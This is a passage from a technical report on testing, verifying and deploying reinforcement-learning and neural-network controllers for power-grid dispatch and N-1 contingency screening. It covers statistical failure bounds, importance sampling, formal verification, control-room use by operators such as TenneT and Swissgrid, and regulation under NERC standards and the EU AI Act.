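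| Statistical bound | A ceiling on the failure rate, at a stated confidence | Conditions that the sampling never produces |
| Formal verification | No input in a chosen set breaks a limit in the model | Inputs outside the set, later time steps, errors in the model |

A policy with a high mean reward can still be unsafe. In the 118-bus task of Pan and colleagues, the policy with the lowest operating cost, and so the highest reward, overloaded lines in more than a third of half-hours. A stress test reveals little if the stress is mild. In the same benchmark's electricity-market task, the scarce-wind test lowers wind output by 5 per cent. Day-ahead forecast errors for Belgium's offshore fleet have a standard deviation of more than 11 per cent of capacity, so the test is milder than an ordinary forecast error.

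Pan and colleagues report 95 per cent confidence intervals that describe the spread across five training runs. An operator would install one policy from one run and would want to know that policy's failure rate, which these intervals do not give.

### Eighty-two years without a failure

Suppose a policy fails on any given day with probability $p$, independently of other days. The chance of $n$ days without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. After such a record, the largest $p$ that still gives it at least a 5 per cent chance is

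$$p_{95}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

and a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is lower. To claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 days, the tester needs 29,956 failure-free days, or 82 years. One failure during the test raises the requirement to about 47,000 days (130 years), and two raise it to about 63,000 (172 years).

Published tests are far shorter. Pan and colleagues test each trained policy on 10 to 50 episodes, each one day long in the 118-bus task. Their constrained policies never ran short of reserves, but even 50 days without a shortfall show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that shortfalls occur on fewer than 5.8 per cent of days, or about 21 days a year.

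Counting time steps instead of days makes a test record look stronger than it is. Papadopoulos and colleagues found no negative damping in 50,000 steps, which would put its rate below 0.006 per cent if the steps were independent. But the steps came from 500 load trajectories, and neighbouring steps in a trajectory are much alike. Counting trajectories instead gives an upper bound of 0.6 per cent.

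Real days aren't independent either, because one cold, calm spell can strain the grid for a week. If the policy always succeeded or failed on all five days of a spell, the 82 years would become 410. The count also restarts whenever someone retrains the policy or changes the network.

A simulator can supply the days. On one graphics processor, Pan and colleagues' software computes about 54,000 steps of the 118-bus task per second, so 30,000 days of 48 half-hour steps take less than half a minute. Such a run bounds the failure rate in the simulator. But the test data for this task cover only January to March 2026, about 90 days, so the run would repeat each day more than 300 times and could not include a summer heat wave or any storm that did not occur in those three months.

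### Sampling the dangerous days more often

Plain simulation spends most of its effort on uneventful days. Importance sampling draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. If $f(x)$ is the probability density of the conditions $x$ in normal operation and $g(x)$ is the density that the tester samples from, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{failure at }x_i]\;\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

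Suppose a policy fails whenever wind output falls short of the forecast by more than 3.72 standard deviations, which happens about once in 10,000 draws from a normal distribution. Plain simulation needs about a million samples to estimate that rate with a standard error of 10 per cent of its value. If the tester instead centres the sampling distribution on a shortfall of 3.72 standard deviations, about half of the samples are failures, each given a small weight to correct for the oversampling, and about 420 samples give the same accuracy.

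The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the policy also fails when wind output exceeds the forecast by more than 3.72 standard deviations, because the voltage rises too high. The true failure rate is then 2 in 10,000, but the shifted samples almost never reach this second region. The estimate stays at 1 in 10,000, and its standard error looks as small as before.

The tester also has to know how likely the dangerous conditions are. If storms that shut down a wind fleet are five times as common in reality as in the weather model, the estimated rate of storm failures will be one-fifth of the true rate, no matter how many samples the tester draws.

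Long episodes cause a numerical problem as well, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. In a four-week run of 8,064 steps, shifting the wind's random changes by a tenth of a standard deviation in each step spreads the weights so widely that one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale is a factor of about 8,000. A few runs then largely determine the estimate.

### Auditing a sample of outages

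A statistical bound can also apply to the list of possible outages at a single operating point. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) uses one to avoid calculating the full alternating-current (AC) power flow after every outage. The method first scores all outages with the linear outage factors, then calculates the full power flow for a random sample of them. Starting from the outages that look safest, it widens the range it can skip as long as the bound on the share of violations in that range stays under a chosen limit. It calculates the full power flow for every outage outside the range.

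The bound holds even if a policy steers the grid into unfamiliar conditions, because the sample comes from the operating point the controller has just chosen. On grids of 118, 300 and 1,354 buses, the share of violations stayed within the budget, and the method avoided 29 to 75 per cent of the full calculations. Manoharan tested the method with an optimisation-based redispatch controller and left trained policies to later work.

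The results for the simpler screens in the comparison matter for every filter and reward that computes $\rho^{\text{sec}}$ from linear outage factors. With a skip threshold set on past data and a budget of 15 per cent, the share of skipped outages that would overload a line reached 50 to 86 per cent on the 118-bus and 1,354-bus grids under stress. On the 1,354-bus grid, the linear score predicted no overload for 97 per cent of the outages that caused one.

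A budget of 15 per cent is much weaker than N-1 security, which allows no violations, and Manoharan does not offer the method as a replacement where rules require a check of every outage. A stricter budget soon removes the saving. It takes 19 sampled outages, all without violations, to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 15 per cent of outages violate a limit, and 299 to show that fewer than 1 per cent do. The 118-bus grid has only 186 lines, so checking every line outage takes fewer checks than the stricter test.

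### Verifying a neural network step by step

Formal verification covers a whole continuous range of inputs at once. Suppose a small network for the two-line grid reads the demand $d$ and the wind $w$ at bus B and sets generator B to

$$p_B=0.95\,z,\qquad z=\max(0,\hat z),\qquad \hat z=d-w-100$$

Plant A supplies the rest, $p_A=d-w-p_B$. The correct weight is 1, but training stopped at 0.95. Verification then takes four steps:

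1. The tester chooses a box of possible inputs, here a demand of 140 to 150 MW and wind of 0 to 50 MW.
2. The tester states the property to prove, here that A never delivers more than 100 MW.
3. The program passes bounds through each layer. The net load $d-w$ lies between 90 and 150 MW, so $\hat z$ lies between −10 and 50, $z$ between 0 and 50, and $p_B$ between 0 and 47.5 MW. A's output is therefore at most 150 − 0 = 150 MW.
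4. If the bound is too loose to settle the matter, as it is here, the program divides the problem into cases or solves it exactly.

The bound of 150 MW is loose because it combines the highest net load with the lowest output of B, but the two never occur together. An exact method treats the two states of the neuron separately. When the neuron is off, the net load and A's output are both at most 100 MW. When it is on, A delivers 100 + 0.05 × ($d-w$ − 100) MW, which is at most 102.5. The worst violation in the box is therefore 2.5 MW, and it occurs with 150 MW of demand and no wind, so a test on a windy day would show a smaller violation.

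For a larger network, an integer programme does the same with a variable $r$ for every neuron, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off:

$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge\hat z,\qquad z\le\hat z^{\max}r,\qquad z\le\hat z-\hat z^{\min}(1-r)$$

The solver searches for the largest violation over all inputs in the box and all on–off patterns of the neurons. Each neuron can double the number of patterns, so the running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

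Newer tools use linear bounds, which are tighter than interval bounds and much faster to compute than the integer programme. In the example, $z$ is never smaller than $\hat z$. Substituting $\hat z$ for $z$ in the formula for A's output gives a limit of 102.5 MW, because the substitution preserves the relationship between net load and B's output.

### Verified networks for power grids

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, introduced this kind of proof to power systems. Their networks classified operating points as safe or unsafe, mostly by N-1 security, on grids of 9, 14 and 162 buses, but did not dispatch anything. For a 162-bus classifier with 400 neurons, the integer programme was still unsolved after 50 minutes. With 80 per cent of the network's connections removed, solving it took 22 seconds.

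The proof also revealed an error in the classifier, which had a test accuracy above 99 per cent. The classifier accepted a dispatch in which no unit ran above 65.2 per cent of its range, but every secure dispatch has at least one unit at 66.2 per cent or higher.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, verified networks that produce a dispatch, on grids of up to 793 buses. The networks learned by copying an optimiser, not by reinforcement learning, but the same verification tools apply to any trained policy with a similar structure. The verification covered each load varying between 60 and 100 per cent of its nominal value. For networks that set generator output and voltage directly, the table shows how far a generator's output exceeds its limits, in per unit (one unit is usually 100 MW).

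| Grid | Worst case in 5,000 tests | Proven ceiling, ordinary training | Proven ceiling, training that penalises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0 | 2.37 | 1.31 |
| 118 buses | 0 | 6.06 | 1.14 |
| 300 buses | 0 | 29.73 | 16.50 |
| 793 buses | 0 | 38.86 | 4.11 |

The true worst violation lies between the largest violation found in testing and the proven upper bound. For the ordinary neural network on the 793-bus system, that range is 0 to 38.86 units, and it is this wide partly because the search was limited to five minutes. Adding the bound to the training penalty cut the bound by about 90% on that system without making the network's dispatch more expensive.

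An operator can clip a generator's output to its limits, so proofs about line flows would be more useful than proofs about generator limits. Line-flow proofs aren't possible for these networks, because an iterative solver calculates the flows afterwards and the proof can't carry bounds through it. Giraud and colleagues therefore also trained networks that predict the voltage at every bus, and a formula then gives the flows. On the 57-bus grid, they proved that such a network overloads no line for any demand in the box.

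That proof covers flows for a different demand from the one customers draw, because the predicted voltages don't correspond exactly to the actual demand. At individual buses the mismatch averaged about 1.6 per cent of active demand on the 57-bus grid and 15 per cent on the 793-bus grid. The limits also apply only with every line in service, so none of these results concerns N-1 security.

Verifying neural networks for AC dispatch has since become a standard test problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a problem in which extra layers compute the violations of power balance, line limits and generator limits, so that a general-purpose verifier can bound them.

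### From one step to a month

The proofs described so far each concern a single decision. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy that is robust at every step can still become unsafe as errors accumulate, because its own actions determine the states it meets next. For example, the drifting store could still run empty even if the scheduling error were proved never to exceed 5 MW.

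Reachability analysis extends the proof over time. It starts from a set of possible states, calculates a set that is certain to contain every state reachable one step later, and repeats this from the new set. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how the linear-bound tools can do this for a neural network combined with the equations of the system it controls. If no set in the sequence contains an unsafe state, no run from the starting set can reach one within those steps.

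Each set is a little larger than necessary, and the excess accumulates. In the earlier example of the half-full 2,000 MWh store, the rule corrects one twelfth of the shortfall each hour, so errors of up to 5 MW in either direction never move the store more than 60 MWh from its target. A crude interval calculation treats the stored energy and the correction as if they were unrelated, so the correction widens the calculated range instead of narrowing it. After about 35 hours, that range includes an empty store.

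A single-step proof can cover a month if it shows that every state within 60 MWh of the target leads to another state within 60 MWh of it, whatever the error. No later step can then leave that range. Runtime filters with recursive feasibility use the same idea, and Lyapunov functions are a related tool for proving stability. On a real grid, it is hard to find such a set for all generators, lines and stores together, and to prove that the trained policy never takes the grid outside it. Marzari and colleagues note that a learned certificate of this kind must itself be verified.

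Over a month, any realistic set of possible wind patterns includes windless weeks in which no policy could avoid a shortage. A proof has to exclude those weeks, so it covers only the remaining weather, and more computation cannot remove this limit. Giraud and colleagues leave even ramp limits, which link just two consecutive time steps, to future work.

### A screening network that misses no dangerous outage

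Guarantees are easier to obtain for a network that only checks a dispatch. In *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks*, Christianson, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained such a network to predict whether a dispatch would respect all line limits after any listed pair of line outages. Because a missed violation could start a chain of failures, they designed the network never to miss one.

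In the linear flow model, the secure dispatches form a region with flat sides, one for each line limit after each outage:

$$a_j^{\top}x\le b_j$$

where $x$ lists the net power injected at each bus. The network has a restricted structure, with non-negative weights between its layers, so the dispatches it accepts also form a convex region, without dents or holes. For every limit $j$, an optimiser can then reliably find the highest value $z_j$ that $a_j^{\top}x$ reaches anywhere in the accepted region. If $z_j$ exceeds $b_j$ for some limit, the program shrinks the whole region by the factor

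$$r=\max_j\frac{z_j}{b_j}$$

If a network for the two-line grid accepted up to 103 MW from A, the factor would be 1.03 and the shrunken region would end at exactly 100 MW. Shrinking also discards secure dispatches. In the 26 dimensions needed for the test grid, a factor of 1.1 makes the region's volume about 12 times smaller. Christianson and colleagues therefore shrink the region during training, so that the network learns a shape that needs little shrinking.

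| Screening method on a 39-bus grid | Insecure dispatches accepted | Secure dispatches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 1% to 3% | 0.5% to 1% |
| Network with the guarantee | 0 | 2% to 5% |

If all 288 dispatches in a day were secure, the guaranteed network would raise 6 to 14 false alarms, and a full check could clear each one. The network ran 10 to 20 times as fast as checking every limit. Using its smallest version as a constraint in the dispatch problem made the solver almost ten times as fast and raised the cost by no more than 0.1 per cent on average.

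The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Power flows follow the linear model.
- The network of lines is the one used in training. Maintenance on a line changes every $a_j$, and the network needs retraining.
- The list of outages leaves out those that would split the grid. It also omits those that would break a limit in more than 90 per cent of cases, which the researchers say operators should handle separately.

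The false-alarm rate also depends on the data. Christianson and colleagues drew demand at random around its nominal value and gave every line the same 1,600 MW limit. Real demand would probably put more dispatches in parts of the region that the network never learned to fit closely, causing more false alarms.

### What simulators leave out

This guarantee relies on the linear flow model, and so do the 118-bus task of Pan and colleagues and the storage tests of Hu and colleagues. A policy with no violations in those tests may therefore still violate limits on a real grid, most likely when the grid is heavily loaded.

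Test grids are also small. The studies described here ran reinforcement-learning policies for dispatch or switching on grids with at most 118 substations, whereas the western North American model that Venkatasubramanian and colleagues analysed has 29,680 buses. Larger grids have more outages to check and more ways to oscillate, and verification takes longer because the neural networks have more inputs and outputs.

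Simulators often use synthetic weather and demand. RL2Grid solves the nonlinear power-flow equations, but Marchesini and colleagues use a program to produce realistic series for its demand and generation. On a real grid, sensors also fail, data arrive late and plants don't always follow instructions. Pan and colleagues use public records of demand and wind, but warn that strong results on their benchmark don't guarantee safe operation of a real grid.

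Simulators usually draw line failures at random, which is a weak test of N-1 security. Suppose a simulator disconnects one randomly chosen line a day on a grid with 186 lines. In a four-week episode, any particular line has a 14 per cent chance of failing, and it is unlikely to fail in the few hours when its loss would do the most harm. A policy can learn to neglect that line and still survive nearly every episode. An exhaustive check instead calculates the flows after each of the 186 outages at every step, whether or not any line fails.

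Such a check is fast but unreliable under stress with linear factors, and slow with the full equations. To speed up the nonlinear check, Rahman, Qin and Kekatos (2026), in *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network*, train one neural network to solve the power flow of the intact grid. They represent a missing line by changing the injections at its two ends, much like the fictitious injection that yields the linear outage factor. The right injections depend on the voltages after the outage, so the program runs the network repeatedly until its answer stops changing. On the 118-bus grid, they certified that this process converges for every single-line outage they tested. The certificate doesn't guarantee accuracy, which depends on how well the network learned to solve the intact grid.

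## Rules, human approval and use in control rooms

A policy that passes every simulator test still needs an operator willing to install it. As of December 2026, no grid operator appears to have published an account of using a reinforcement-learning policy to make security-constrained dispatch decisions on a live network. Operators do use machine learning for forecasting, and a few also run software that proposes switching actions or automatically buys balancing energy.

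### Forecasts and switching advice

Forecasting is the most established use of machine learning in the power sector. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, utilities already apply deep learning to load and weather forecasts. For real-time operation, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) states only that machine-learning decision support "can assist" operators, which describes a possibility rather than a system in service.

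PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, takes a similar position. After its own experiments, PJM (2024) concluded that the technology would take time to reach its potential. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, reports on an October meeting about how to weigh risk against value when reliability is not negotiable. Khan writes, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid," and names outage planning, forecasting and checks on how well plants follow their dispatch as tasks for AI tools. The only tool Khan describes as already in use reviews applications to connect new plants.

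European operators have gone further with switching advice, though mostly without learned policies. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a survey by the British system operator NESO, reports that 13 operators worldwide have partly developed tools in operation, with savings of up to 100 million dollars. In most cases a support team runs the simulations and passes the results to the control room. Only a few operators have begun to use machine learning for this, and no tool yet handles thermal, voltage and stability limits together, automatically and at scale.

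TenneT's GridOptions tool advises operators on substation arrangements. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version that covers nine substations in the Dutch 110 kV grid. It calculates linear power flows for every permitted arrangement, with all lines in service and after each outage. A search then selects 20 to 30 daily plans, which are checked with TenneT's usual nonlinear software. Simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent, but the detailed analysis over many days had not yet been done.

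Elia Group, which runs grids in Belgium and Germany, is building a similar optimiser. The German project *InnOpTEM* included reinforcement learning with several agents as one of four approaches. The project's results serve mainly as decision support.

### Learned voltage control

Reinforcement learning has come closest to the control room in voltage control, where a policy adjusts generators' voltage settings or transformer taps. In *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Diao, Wang and colleagues at a US institute of China's State Grid tested an early agent on a simulated 14-bus grid. In 2020, Diao, Shi and others reported that a prototype in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu subsidiary exchanged data with the operator's software every five minutes. They evaluated it on snapshots of the real grid, so the resulting voltages were calculated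 rather than measured after the agent had acted.

*Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) considers the questions that operators ask about such agents. Several of the researchers work for ISO New England, a US grid operator. Despite the title, all the tests ran in simulation.

The researchers tested whether agents can cope with errors in the network model and with outages. Agents trained on models with line impedances wrong by up to 20 per cent still corrected voltages almost as efficiently when tested on the correct model. On a New England model reduced to about 1,200 buses, an agent faced ten outages or pairs of outages that were absent from its training, and it corrected every voltage violation in one step across 5,000 scenarios. Without a reward for leaving equipment alone, an agent needlessly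 moved all 17 tap changers in about a quarter of the test cases.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the agents are suitable for real grids. The 5,000 scenarios contain only ten outage cases, which the researchers chose. The reward is based on steady voltages, so a high score is little evidence of how the agents affect line loadings or the seconds after an action, the timescale on which plants tripped one after another in Spain. The researchers name incomplete data as a main obstacle to deployment, but none of their experiments removes measurements.

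Elia has also tried software that advises on voltage control. N-SIDE, which supplied the software, reports in *Tertiary Voltage Control Optimization* that the trial succeeded.

### Software that acts without approval

The closest example to automatic dispatch is in Switzerland. When production and consumption deviate from the schedule, the transmission operator Swissgrid buys control energy from plants to make up the difference. Its software now estimates the coming need, picks the cheapest offers and activates them without operator approval. Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, writes that Swissgrid put the software into operation between January and May 2025 and that operators regularly check the results.

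Steiner, a communication manager at Swissgrid, gives no figures for cost or errors and does not name the method, which may combine a learned forecast with an ordinary optimiser. The software's task is narrower than security-constrained dispatch, because it decides how much balancing energy to buy and from whom. Steiner's account does not cover line outages.

In China, the Yalong River Hydropower Development Company launched an AI platform in July 2026 for its 10 GW group of hydro, wind and solar plants in Sichuan. *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the platform handles forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and trading. According to a company manager, a forecasting and planning workflow that took one to two hours now takes about ten minutes, and river inflow forecasts are about 5 per cent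 more accurate. The article gives no results for dispatch and does not say whether staff approve the schedules. The company runs power plants, so the grid operator is responsible for the N-1 security of the surrounding network.

### Who answers for N-1 security

NERC, the North American reliability organisation, develops and enforces mandatory standards together with regulators (Robb, March 2026 testimony). Standard TOP-001 requires each transmission operator to act to keep its area reliable and to ensure that real-time conditions are assessed at least every 30 minutes. Another standard requires certified staff in real-time operating positions. The operator keeps these duties whatever software it uses and cannot transfer them to a supplier. NERC has discussed AI in real-time operations in a non-binding white paper.

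Some standards matter for learned policies without mentioning them. In February, FERC approved three petitions for standards on the data and models that planners and operators need (Federal Register, 2026). Runtime filters depend on such models.

In Europe, the 2017 operating guideline puts the duty on each transmission system operator. It allows exceptions, including for the time an operator needs to prepare and carry out a remedy. Practice can be looser than the guideline. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis based on visits to a TenneT control room, reports that operators may temporarily let the loading after an outage reach 100 to 120 per cent. In the two-line grid, that would save up to 800 dollars an hour. Operators do this knowingly and watch the grid while it lasts, but a policy trained to imitate their records could learn to allow such loading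 routinely without watching the grid.

State regulators have started to ask utilities which AI systems they use. On 17 September 2026, New York's commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to file an inventory of their AI systems. Utility Dive reports that the commission's definition covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it would include those that give switching advice.

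### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The preamble describes such components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A learned screening network that blocks insecure dispatches fits this description well. A dispatch policy fits it less clearly, because a grid cannot run without dispatch. However, the Act's general definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people or property. A filter that only solves power-flow equations and an optimisation problem probably isn't an AI system under the Act.

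Developers can avoid the high-risk class if their system does not materially influence decisions, but that would be hard to argue when the tool's purpose is to propose switching actions.

Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, and demonstrate accuracy and robustness. They must also design the system so that a person can override or stop it and stays aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on 2 December 2027 for this class of system.

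### What human approval can achieve

The usual safety argument for advice is that a person approves each action, so a bad one never reaches the grid. But waiting for approval can make dispatch more expensive. In the earlier example of a two-step wind drop in the two-line grid, if an operator needs one five-minute step to approve a higher output from B, B can't start to climb until the second step. It then has to run at 30 MW beforehand instead of 10, which raises the cost of the precaution from 400 to 1,200 dollars an hour.

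Operators can also check only a limited number of suggestions. Viebahn and colleagues found that generating a new set of plans for every day with GridOptions risked overloading operators, who had to understand each unfamiliar plan before using it. The first deployment therefore uses a fixed shortlist, which the software checks against each day's forecast. TenneT updates the list about once a month, after reviewing new plans with the operators. People thus approve most of the options in advance, when they have time to study them.

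Koster's observations of eight operators over two half-shifts, and conversations with four of them, suggest why this works better. During a congestion event, the operators concentrated on the immediate problem, sometimes watching only the chart of line loadings, and further information hindered them. Forecasts ran only every one to three hours, so operators spent much of their effort comparing them with live data. When an overload occurred that no forecast had shown, a senior operator isolated part of the grid as a quick fix, which temporarily put the system at greater risk. This is a small sample from one control room, where GridOptions was at an early stage.

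Over-reliance and loss of practice are harder to observe. Koster reviews research from other fields in which people accept wrong suggestions, miss problems that the software doesn't flag, and lose skills they no longer use. The study did not measure these effects at TenneT, but they are more likely in dispatch if dangerous proposals are rare. If one proposal in 100,000 is dangerous, a policy that makes 288 proposals a day produces one about every 347 days. With five crews sharing the work, each would see one roughly every five years, and a better policy would give them even less practice. Grid operators could put known bad proposals into simulator exercises and count how many the crew rejects, which would show how much protection approval provides.

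Swissgrid's staff hardly used its software while it only gave advice, partly because using it took so much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to raise the usage rate, which the project team aimed to maximize. A high usage rate shows that people act on the suggestions, but not that they check them.

### Introducing a policy in stages

An operator can limit the risk by widening a policy's authority step by step. Each stage produces evidence that the one before could not.

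| Stage | What the policy does | What the operator learns | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Receives live data and records its proposals, while the present system runs the grid | How often a proposal would break a limit, including after an outage; how the policy handles late or missing data | Effects that build up through the policy's own actions |
| Advice | Proposes actions that a person may carry out | Which proposals operators refuse and why; how long a check takes | What the refused proposals would have done; operation without a person |
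| Limited automatic action | Acts within a fixed band, behind a runtime filter | Real consequences over weeks; how often the filter or the fallback steps in | Anything outside the band |

Silent running can't reveal drift, such as the steady 5 MW error that slowly empties a store, because the present system keeps the store balanced. The record shows the small error but never an empty store. To find the drift, the tester has to replay the recorded weather and demand in a simulator where the effects of the policy's own decisions accumulate. Silent running can also miss rare failures, since a policy that makes a dangerous proposal on about 3 per cent of days could still go three months without one.

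In the advice stage, operators' refusals are as useful as their approvals. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (2026), Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues showed proposed configurations to European operators and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into constraints, such as creating no new congestion, keeping voltage angles safe and coordinating with neighbouring grids. A developer could add the same constraints to a policy's reward or its filter.

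When a policy acts automatically, keeping it within a band around the optimiser's setpoint can contain the harm even if the policy is bad. In the two-line grid without wind, the optimiser could set A to 90 MW and let the policy move it by up to 10 MW in either direction. A then never exceeds 100 MW, and the grid stays N-1 secure whatever the policy does. The margin costs 400 dollars an hour when the policy leaves A at 90 MW. The optimiser has to recompute the band whenever a line rating or the network changes.

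Swissgrid moved from advice to full automation within months, after the teams decided, in Steiner's words, to "simply give it a try". This approach is easier to justify for balancing energy, which operators can correct within minutes, than for a dispatch that has to survive the loss of a line. For such a dispatch, the operator should set the conditions for each step toward automation, and for going back, before the trial begins. A retrained policy should return to silent running.
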